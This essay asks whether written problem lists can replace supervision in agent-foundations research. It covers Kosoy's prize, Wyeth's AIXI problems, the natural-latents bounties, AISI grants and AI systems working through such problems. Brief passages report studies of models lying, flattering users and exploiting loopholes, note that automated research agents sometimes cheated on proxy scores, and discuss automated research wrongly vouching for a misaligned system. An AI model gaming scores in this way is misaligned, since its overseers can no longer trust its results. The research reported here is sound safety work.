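A prize provided a rough test of the second point. In September 2022 ALTER, an Israeli research organisation, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda in the following year. Kosoy, who ran the contest, listed eight topics, including reinforcement learning with traps. To count as substantial, an entry had to contain either a relevant new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition "with an array of natural properties". She also named four known results that would have met this standard when they were new.

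These are unusually good terms for a contest about definition problems, because Kosoy did not have to know the right definition beforehand and entrants could compare their work with the examples. Each judge would give up to four points, for a maximum of sixteen, and an entry would need at least twelve to win.

Entrants did not get a supervisor. ALTER promised no guidance or mentorship, and Kosoy regarded this as an advantage because her main reason for holding the contest was to find and hire people who needed very little. She did expect to comment on well-written research proposals, and entrants could ask her or a collaborator technical questions online.

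One reader thanked her for announcing the deadline early, and another regretted being far from good enough to contribute. The contest received one submission, which was not good enough to win.

No newcomer succeeded in a year, even with a list of topics, a fairly clear standard, a large prize and some access to the author. That fits Kosoy's view that competent people are scarce. But many competent people may never have heard of the contest, and those who did would have needed months of work, much of it learning the background, for an uncertain reward.

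### Wyeth's open problems about AIXI

Wyeth also starts from AIXI, but he thinks the theory is in much better shape than its critics believe and wants to finish it. He wrote his list of open problems as a second-year doctoral student supervised by Hutter and the computer scientist Ming Li. The list contains more than thirty problems and subproblems, most of them mathematical.

Wyeth hoped that a decent mathematician would read the list, understand enough to find a topic interesting, consult the literature, perhaps ask him a couple of questions, and then start solving problems. A list used this way would come close to replacing a supervisor. He asked only that people tell him what they were working on, to avoid duplicated work, and he was open to collaboration.

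This plan relies heavily on the literature. Wyeth assumed that readers had a copy of Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and also referred them to two books on AIXI and a textbook on the mathematics of program length. He warned that nearly every problem would require some reading, even for people with a strong mathematical background, and that some of the problems might already have solutions he didn't know about.

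One of his clearest proof problems is to find out exactly how uncomputable AIXI is. Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank problems that no program can solve. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines a set of numbers as Σₙ if one can describe its members with n alternating uses of "there is" and "for all", starting with "there is", followed by a condition a computer can check. The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, is Σ₁ because a program stops if there is a step at which it has stopped. A set is Πₙ if the numbers outside it form a Σₙ set, and Δₙ if it is both Σₙ and Πₙ.

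The levels also correspond to what a computer can solve with different oracles, which answer questions no ordinary computer can. An ordinary computer can solve exactly the problems at Δ₁. With an oracle for the halting problem, it can solve those at Δ₂. These are also the problems for which an ordinary program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has. With an oracle for the halting problem of computers that have the first oracle, a computer can solve the problems at Δ₃.

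Researchers had proved the following bounds for the usual definition of AIXI:

| Version | No harder than | At least as hard as |
|---|---|---|
| Exact AIXI | Δ₃ | Σ₁ |
| AIXI that may fall slightly short of the best action | Δ₂ | Σ₁ |

The exact version is therefore at least as hard as the halting problem and no harder than Δ₃. A slightly different definition, which sums rewards differently when a hypothesis might stop producing output, has an upper bound of Δ₄. Wyeth wants to know exactly where AIXI lies within these bounds. Somebody could lower the upper bound by describing a procedure that needs a weaker oracle, or raise the lower bound by showing how AIXI could be used to solve a problem harder than the halting problem. A logician who had never met Wyeth could check either result.

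Other entries are less precise than they look. Wyeth asks whether an agent that chooses actions by sampling from an ideal predictor would be "competent and/or dangerous", guesses that it wouldn't work by default, and adds "Prove it." A reader would first have to define competence and danger. Another problem is to find a text that would make the ideal predictor output the program of a capable agent. Wyeth suggests that anyone who succeeds should perhaps keep the details private. A newcomer might also want advice on whether a result is safe to publish.

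Wyeth has marked two entries "done" and three "mostly done", and he did the work on all five himself. He also mentions his own unverified attempt at a sixth, but he doesn't credit any solution to a reader.

Most of the finished items concern semimeasures, which are probabilities that, like AIXI's, can add up to less than 1, and how to give AIXI goals other than reward. Wyeth and Hutter published work on both topics in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Wyeth had evidently been right that semimeasures were neglected, since the paper says he and Hutter knew of no earlier published theory of semimeasures on infinite sequences beyond some conjectures and suggestions by Hutter and others.

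He also worked on a topic from the list with Jessica Taylor, AIXI's inventor Hutter, and Leike, whose thesis he had told readers to keep at hand. The question was how agents can learn about each other when each one's hypotheses have to include the others. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows, among other things, that a program can approach the answers of a suitable reflective oracle through successive guesses, whatever finite set of outputs the agents use. Wyeth wrote in *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem* (2025) that the work revisited and further formalised an older paper by Leike and colleagues.

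In June 2026 Wyeth published "The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions", a post on another topic from his list. This pattern is weaker evidence against lists than it first appears, because he had said at the start that he was already pursuing many of the problems for his doctorate. A mathematician looking for a problem might reasonably avoid the thesis topics of a student with a head start and two expert supervisors. The list may still have saved people from duplicating his work, especially since he kept marking what he had finished.

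Wyeth listed no explicit mathematical problems about embedded versions of AIXI. He thought the subject was very subtle and his own ideas too exploratory, so he mentioned only some experiments with working prototypes. As the argument about deconfusion predicts, he could write precise problems about AIXI's computability but not about the question that most interests AIXI's critics. Wyeth and Hutter later proved theorems about part of the subject themselves.

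### A bounty for one theorem

In April 2025, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a single conjecture about natural latents, their term for variables that capture what different parts of the world have in common.

In an example that one reader suggested, a cold room may fog your mirror and give you goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, your skin tells you nothing more about the mirror. Once you have seen the mirror, your skin also tells you nothing more about the temperature. If X is the state of the mirror, Y the state of your skin and Λ the temperature, these conditions become

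I(X; Y | Λ) ≤ ε,  I(Λ; Y | X) ≤ ε,  I(Λ; X | Y) ≤ ε

where I is the mutual information of two variables once you know the third, and ε is a small permitted error. A variable that meets these conditions is a stochastic natural latent.

You still don't know the exact temperature, because many temperatures fog the mirror. A deterministic natural latent is one that you can work out almost exactly from either observation, such as whether the room is cold or warm. It keeps the first condition but replaces the other two with

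H(Λ | X) ≤ ε,  H(Λ | Y) ≤ ε

where H measures how uncertain you still are about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one whose error is only a few times larger. Twice or three times would be fine.

The proof is easy when the errors are zero, but small errors make it harder. For example, if you toss a coin with an unknown bias 200 times and then another 200 times, the bias explains everything the two sets of tosses have in common, but you can estimate it only roughly from the tosses. You can usually work out the first binary digit of the bias from either set, but that digit alone doesn't explain everything they share. The proof has to show that a good enough compromise always exists.

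This is a well-posed proof problem with little jargon, and strangers tried it, posting partial arguments, numerical experiments and possible counterexamples in the comments. One of the pair answered many of them in detail, sometimes on the same points a supervisor would have raised, and posted a mathematical trick that might help. His advice was not always reliable. He told one reader that a certain kind of construction would probably fail, and later admitted that it was probably the right kind.

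Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves. In August 2025 they published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and awarded themselves the bounty.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe finding a fatal flaw in the proof. They had planned to try for the bounty in a Dovetail project, mainly to practice this kind of proof, but when the solution appeared, they decided to work through it and improve it instead. They found the flaw in one step after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure. Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples, which showed that the error in that step could be arbitrarily large.

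Alfred and Jeremy then worked part time on the conjecture until January 2026 without settling it. They came close to a proof for the case where X and Y are both yes-or-no variables with even odds. In their searches, the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times worse than the best stochastic one, so they still believed the conjecture. In August 2026, Lorell used a lot of help from AI systems to prove a version with a much larger constant.

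No stranger won the bounty, but this is weak evidence that strangers needed a supervisor, because the two people who understood the problem best had also failed after months of work. Outsiders did well at finding out that the author was wrong, both here and with Kosoy's conjecture. That takes less research taste than choosing a promising direction. A list that included conjectures to attack and proofs to check might therefore suit newcomers better than one with only problems to solve.

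Wentworth and Lorell's second bounty, in May 2025, was for a related theorem. They call a variable a redund if each of two other variables gives all the information about it that the other gives. They asked whether there is always a largest redund, meaning one that contains almost all the information in every other redund. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) offered $500 for an answer, and another $500 if the answer was good enough to solve the first problem too.

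One reader said the problem was attractive to an outsider because it needed very little background, called for one precise theorem, and had probably received serious attention from fewer than ten people. The same reader asked how hard Wentworth and Lorell had tried to solve it and how difficult they expected it to be, which a supervisor would normally tell a student at the start. By the time a reply came, with an apology for the delay, the reader had worked out the answers to most of their other questions.

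Another reader had already come across almost the same problem. They pointed out that it generalises Gács–Körner common information, a known idea in information theory, and that specialists had long struggled with similar questions. They sketched a counterexample using many independent pairs of coins, where the second coin in each pair is a noisy copy of the first. A copy of one coin might count as a redund because its error is just small enough. But the errors add up in a redund that contains all of these copies, and with enough pairs the total exceeds any limit. The reader had not ruled out a cleverer variable that avoids this. The discussion records no payment, and the problem may have been very hard even though it looked easy to start on.

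### Public money and 800 applicants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has put far more money into written problems. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with a long set of problem statements for academics. Many concern supervising AI systems rather than agent foundations, but the theoretical ones are similar in style.

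AISI's *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go directly to their own discipline. Each problem comes with a summary, an explanation of why it matters, examples of subproblems and suggested reading. The list covers some fields in much more detail than others, which AISI says is mostly because its staff and collaborators have spent more time on them.

One entry in AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* contains both a proof problem and a definition problem. It concerns a form of debate in which one AI system breaks a claim into smaller ones and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The existing theorem relies on an algorithm that takes exponentially long. AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable and asks readers to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample". It also asks whether the theorem uses the right definition of stability or a better one exists. An outsider could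 solve the proof problem alone, but would need somebody else's judgement on the definition.

The final heading is for entirely new approaches to building safe AI. It has no subproblems, only a short reading list that includes a paper by Kosoy and a co-author. As in Wyeth's list, the most basic question is described in the least detail.

More than 800 people or teams from 42 countries applied. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 for a total of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). Its examples include projects by well-known economists at Yale and MIT and by two researchers at Stanford. These people already know how to do research but may be unfamiliar with alignment.

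AISI also offered applicants people to work with, as well as a list of problems. According to its timetable, shortlisted applicants worked with a research sponsor for four weeks on their full proposals. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that its alignment team can give successful applicants an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with throughout a project. This is close to the "Reverse MATS" idea of pairing an established scientist with somebody who knows the alignment literature.

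It is too early to judge the results. AISI announced the grants in February 2026 and has not said which listed problems, if any, the projects have solved. It had planned to open another round that summer but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

| List | Kind of problem | Background needed | Contact offered | Known solutions by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's agenda, with ALTER's prize | All three kinds | Learning theory and Kosoy's earlier work | Comments on proposals, answers to questions | None for the prize, but a reader refuted a conjecture |
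| Wyeth's list | Mostly proof problems | Computability, probability, Leike's thesis | A few questions, possible collaboration | None marked |
| First natural latents bounty | Proof problem | Basic information theory | Detailed replies online | None, but two researchers refuted the authors' first proof |
| Second natural latents bounty | Proof problem | Basic information theory | Replies online | None, but a reader sketched a counterexample |
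| AISI's problem statements | All three kinds | Research experience in a relevant discipline | A sponsor for applicants, an expert for grantees | None announced |

Nobody knows how many people seriously tried the problems in the first four rows, so the empty results could mean that strangers failed or that hardly any of them tried. ALTER's prize drew one entry while AISI's grants drew 800 applications, which suggests that a lack of attempts is at least part of the explanation. AISI's smallest grants were £50,000, about the size of ALTER's whole prize, but AISI paid people while they worked, whereas ALTER would have paid only a winner, at the end. Writing a proposal also takes much less time than proving a new theorem. Wyeth and Lorell, who solved problems they had posed themselves, could treat the work as their job, while most of their readers had to fit it around something else.

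## When AI systems work through the lists

AI systems can attempt thousands of listed problems without taking up volunteers' free time. They also allow a cleaner test of a problem statement than human volunteers do, because a model can be limited to the statement and what it learned in training. A volunteer who gets stuck can write to the author, as several readers did with Kosoy and Lorell.

### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

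In 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

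One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that computers can't efficiently find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Subhash Khot had stated the conjecture precisely enough that a model could prove it without clarification from him.

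Computers could also check many of the answers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI acknowledged that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error; none of them had a Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI also revised 14 others, and some of the corrections were to statements and hypotheses.

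This is strong evidence that, at least in well-posed mathematics, a very capable stranger can understand a written problem and tell success from failure without the author. The argument for lists relies on both premises. How much else the model received is uncertain. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't see whether they contained useful hints.

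According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, and thousands of problems led to nothing it published. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted OpenAI to release the unsolved problems too. These might have been just as informative as the published results, since they might show whether the model failed because the problems were hard or because their statements left something out.

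### Why juniors and definitions are different

A junior researcher with the same 4,000 statements would be in a much worse position. The model had learned from far more mathematics than any newcomer has read, and little was lost when it failed. It produced something worth publishing for about one problem in eleven. A junior who succeeded equally often and spent a year on each problem would wait about eleven years on average for a first success. A junior therefore needs someone to choose the right problem and to notice after two months that an approach is hopeless, which OpenAI did not need.

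The release shows even less about definition problems, because mathematicians had already settled what the terms in most of its problems meant, often decades earlier. If given MIRI's domesticity problem, the same model might well return a precise definition of low impact and a Lean proof of every theorem about it, but Lean could not check whether the definition was the right one.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complained in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI had exploited the way mathematicians reward each other for solving problems, when solutions are only a proxy for new understanding. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Understanding matters more in agent foundations than in most of mathematics, because much of the research is meant to reduce confusion.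 A definition can't do that if nobody understands it, whereas a proof can still settle a question.

So far there is little AI work on agent foundations to compare with this. The clearest case is from August 2026, when Lorell proved a weaker version of the natural latents conjecture with a lot of help from AI systems. Nobody seems to have announced an AI solution to a problem on Kosoy's or Wyeth's list. That may only mean that few people have tried, since one of Wyeth's questions, exactly how uncomputable AIXI is, looks like a good candidate.

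Lorell's case also shows that even a proof problem can require judgement. A proof checker can't determine whether the weaker version is good enough, because that depends on what people want to do with natural latents.

### Ten problems with a score

Researchers have had more success handing over a different part of alignment research to AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten ways AI models misbehave, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. They had tests to measure each one.

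For each failure, they ran five AI agents in parallel, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read a survey of earlier work and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

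For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. With three tests, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares. A method that scored 90 per cent on two tests and zero on the third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so agents could not succeed by neglecting a test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and hid one test for each failure from the agents.

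The best methods achieved from 26 to 96 per cent of the possible improvement. The lowest figure was for reducing agreement with users' false beliefs, and the highest was for reducing the exploitation of loopholes in a task. On the hidden tests, the top method did better than the untrained model on all ten failures.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on their own ideas. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had no chance to see how their ideas performed and improve them, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

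A second experiment bears more closely on supervision. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This may be the closest anyone has come to comparing research with and without a supervisor's guidance, although AI agents took the place of junior researchers. The supervisor contributed only one written idea, so the result concerns the choice of a starting point and provides little evidence about repeated contact.

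Written background and access to other agents' results may have mattered more. On the problem of agreeing with users, removing the literature survey reduced the score from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, and removing the forum where agents shared results reduced it from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly luck.

These were construction problems with unusually good requirements, and agents learned whether each attempt met them. People still had to choose the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to aim for when a failure is unknown or nobody has built a test for it.

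*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Agents often misunderstood the spirit of a task when the score was only a proxy for the real question, and some cheated brazenly. A run could produce a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled work, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions.

### Telling good proposals from bad ones

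Nobody has an automatic score for whether a research project is worth doing, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used people's preferences in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

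Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. An AI model had to predict which proposal the researcher preferred. To estimate how well a human expert would do, they used the scores of other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first.

The estimate for humans was 77 per cent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. The others did no better than chance, and the lowest scored about 41 per cent. Someone who guessed on 92 pairs would usually get between 40 and 60 per cent right, so Fable 5's result was only just distinguishable from guessing. For the same reason, a score of 41 per cent doesn't show that a model has consistently bad taste.

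The human result is less impressive than it looks. Researchers agreed with one another on 53 per cent of comparisons before discussing the proposals and 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues counted only the judgements that researchers were strongly confident about after talking. The 77 per cent comes from pairs that also had a large gap in scores, which should be easier to judge.

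If experienced people disagree this much, a junior who adopts one supervisor's taste may be learning that person's quirks. But these researchers were fairly junior themselves and had little time. A reader of *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The same reader objected that Fable 5 had written out very little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might have improved both results.

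One of the models' mistakes is especially relevant to problem lists. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had the same question. Mowshowitz noticed something similar in ordinary use of a newer model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Such a model could do very well on a good problem but waste a lot of effort on a bad one.

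All the *TASTE* proposals were for experiments, so nobody knows how well models would compare two definitions of an agent. Experts in agent foundations may also agree less than these researchers did, because they have fewer results to base their expectations on.

### More solvers for the same lists

AI systems have done best at research where someone can say beforehand what success would look like, such as proving a stated theorem or getting a higher score on a good test. Research on what it means for a system to pursue a goal has a general direction but no such definition of success. Each finding changes what seems worth looking for next, and an early mistake can go unnoticed while people build on it.

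Clear problem lists are now more useful than they were for research with a defined goal. Kosoy said her problems remained unsolved because she had too few competent researchers. If AI systems can provide that competence, an author can get each precise question answered with a few hours of computing, without attracting volunteers or raising prize money. Writing good problems then becomes more of the bottleneck.

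An author can also use AI systems to improve a definition. After proposing a measure of agency, for example, the author could ask a model to prove the theorems that should follow from it and to look for absurd consequences. A model might have found the hole in Kosoy's conjecture about inferring goals from behaviour before she published it. The author would still have to decide which consequences are absurd, but could test many definitions in the time that one used to take.

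The same change makes lists less useful to juniors. Outsiders did some of their best work by refuting conjectures and finding errors in proofs, and AI systems and proof checkers can increasingly do both. Solving a listed problem may also impress employers less, because they can't easily tell how much of the solution came from a model. The ability to pose problems and judge answers remains scarce. The hiring managers and research leads in the 2026 study of talent needs expected research taste to become more valuable for roughly this reason, and taste is where juniors most need supervision.

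AI systems may help juniors develop some of this ability. Someone who writes ten conjectures can now find out within days that four are false and three are trivial, when learning this about one of them might once have taken months. This is good practice at predicting which questions are tractable, but it doesn't teach juniors which questions matter for AI safety, and the *TASTE* results give little reason to rely on a model's assessment of that.

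People may also lose the job of posing problems before long. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had come up with some of its own questions, because these were very specific or went against what experts believed. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody could yet show AI to be better at making conjectures or at final verification, but he expected that to change soon. Still, a model can ask a new question about known mathematical objects without inventing a concept, whereas most of MIRI's 2014 problems needed new concepts.

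Judging answers will be harder to give up, even if the models are honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could persuade people that a dangerously misaligned AI system is safe without any agent trying to deceive them. Some tasks are so hard to supervise that systematic errors escape notice. Human researchers make such errors too, but AI agents that share the same training and data are likely to make related ones. People may then mistake the agents' agreement for independent confirmation, which Bowkis and colleagues give as one way a safety assessment can fail even when no single piece of evidence is wrong. Ten junior researchers who each try to define low impact will probably go wrong in several different ways and can argue about the differences, whereas ten copies of a model might all make the same mistake.

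MIRI worried about this in 2014, when it chose problems it thought people could not safely delegate to AI systems. Delegation also adds to the work of the few people who can judge the results. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. He could wait for a Lean proof, but someone who receives fifty AI-written definitions of agency has to read them. In agent foundations, that person is likely to be one of the few senior researchers who already have too little time for juniors.
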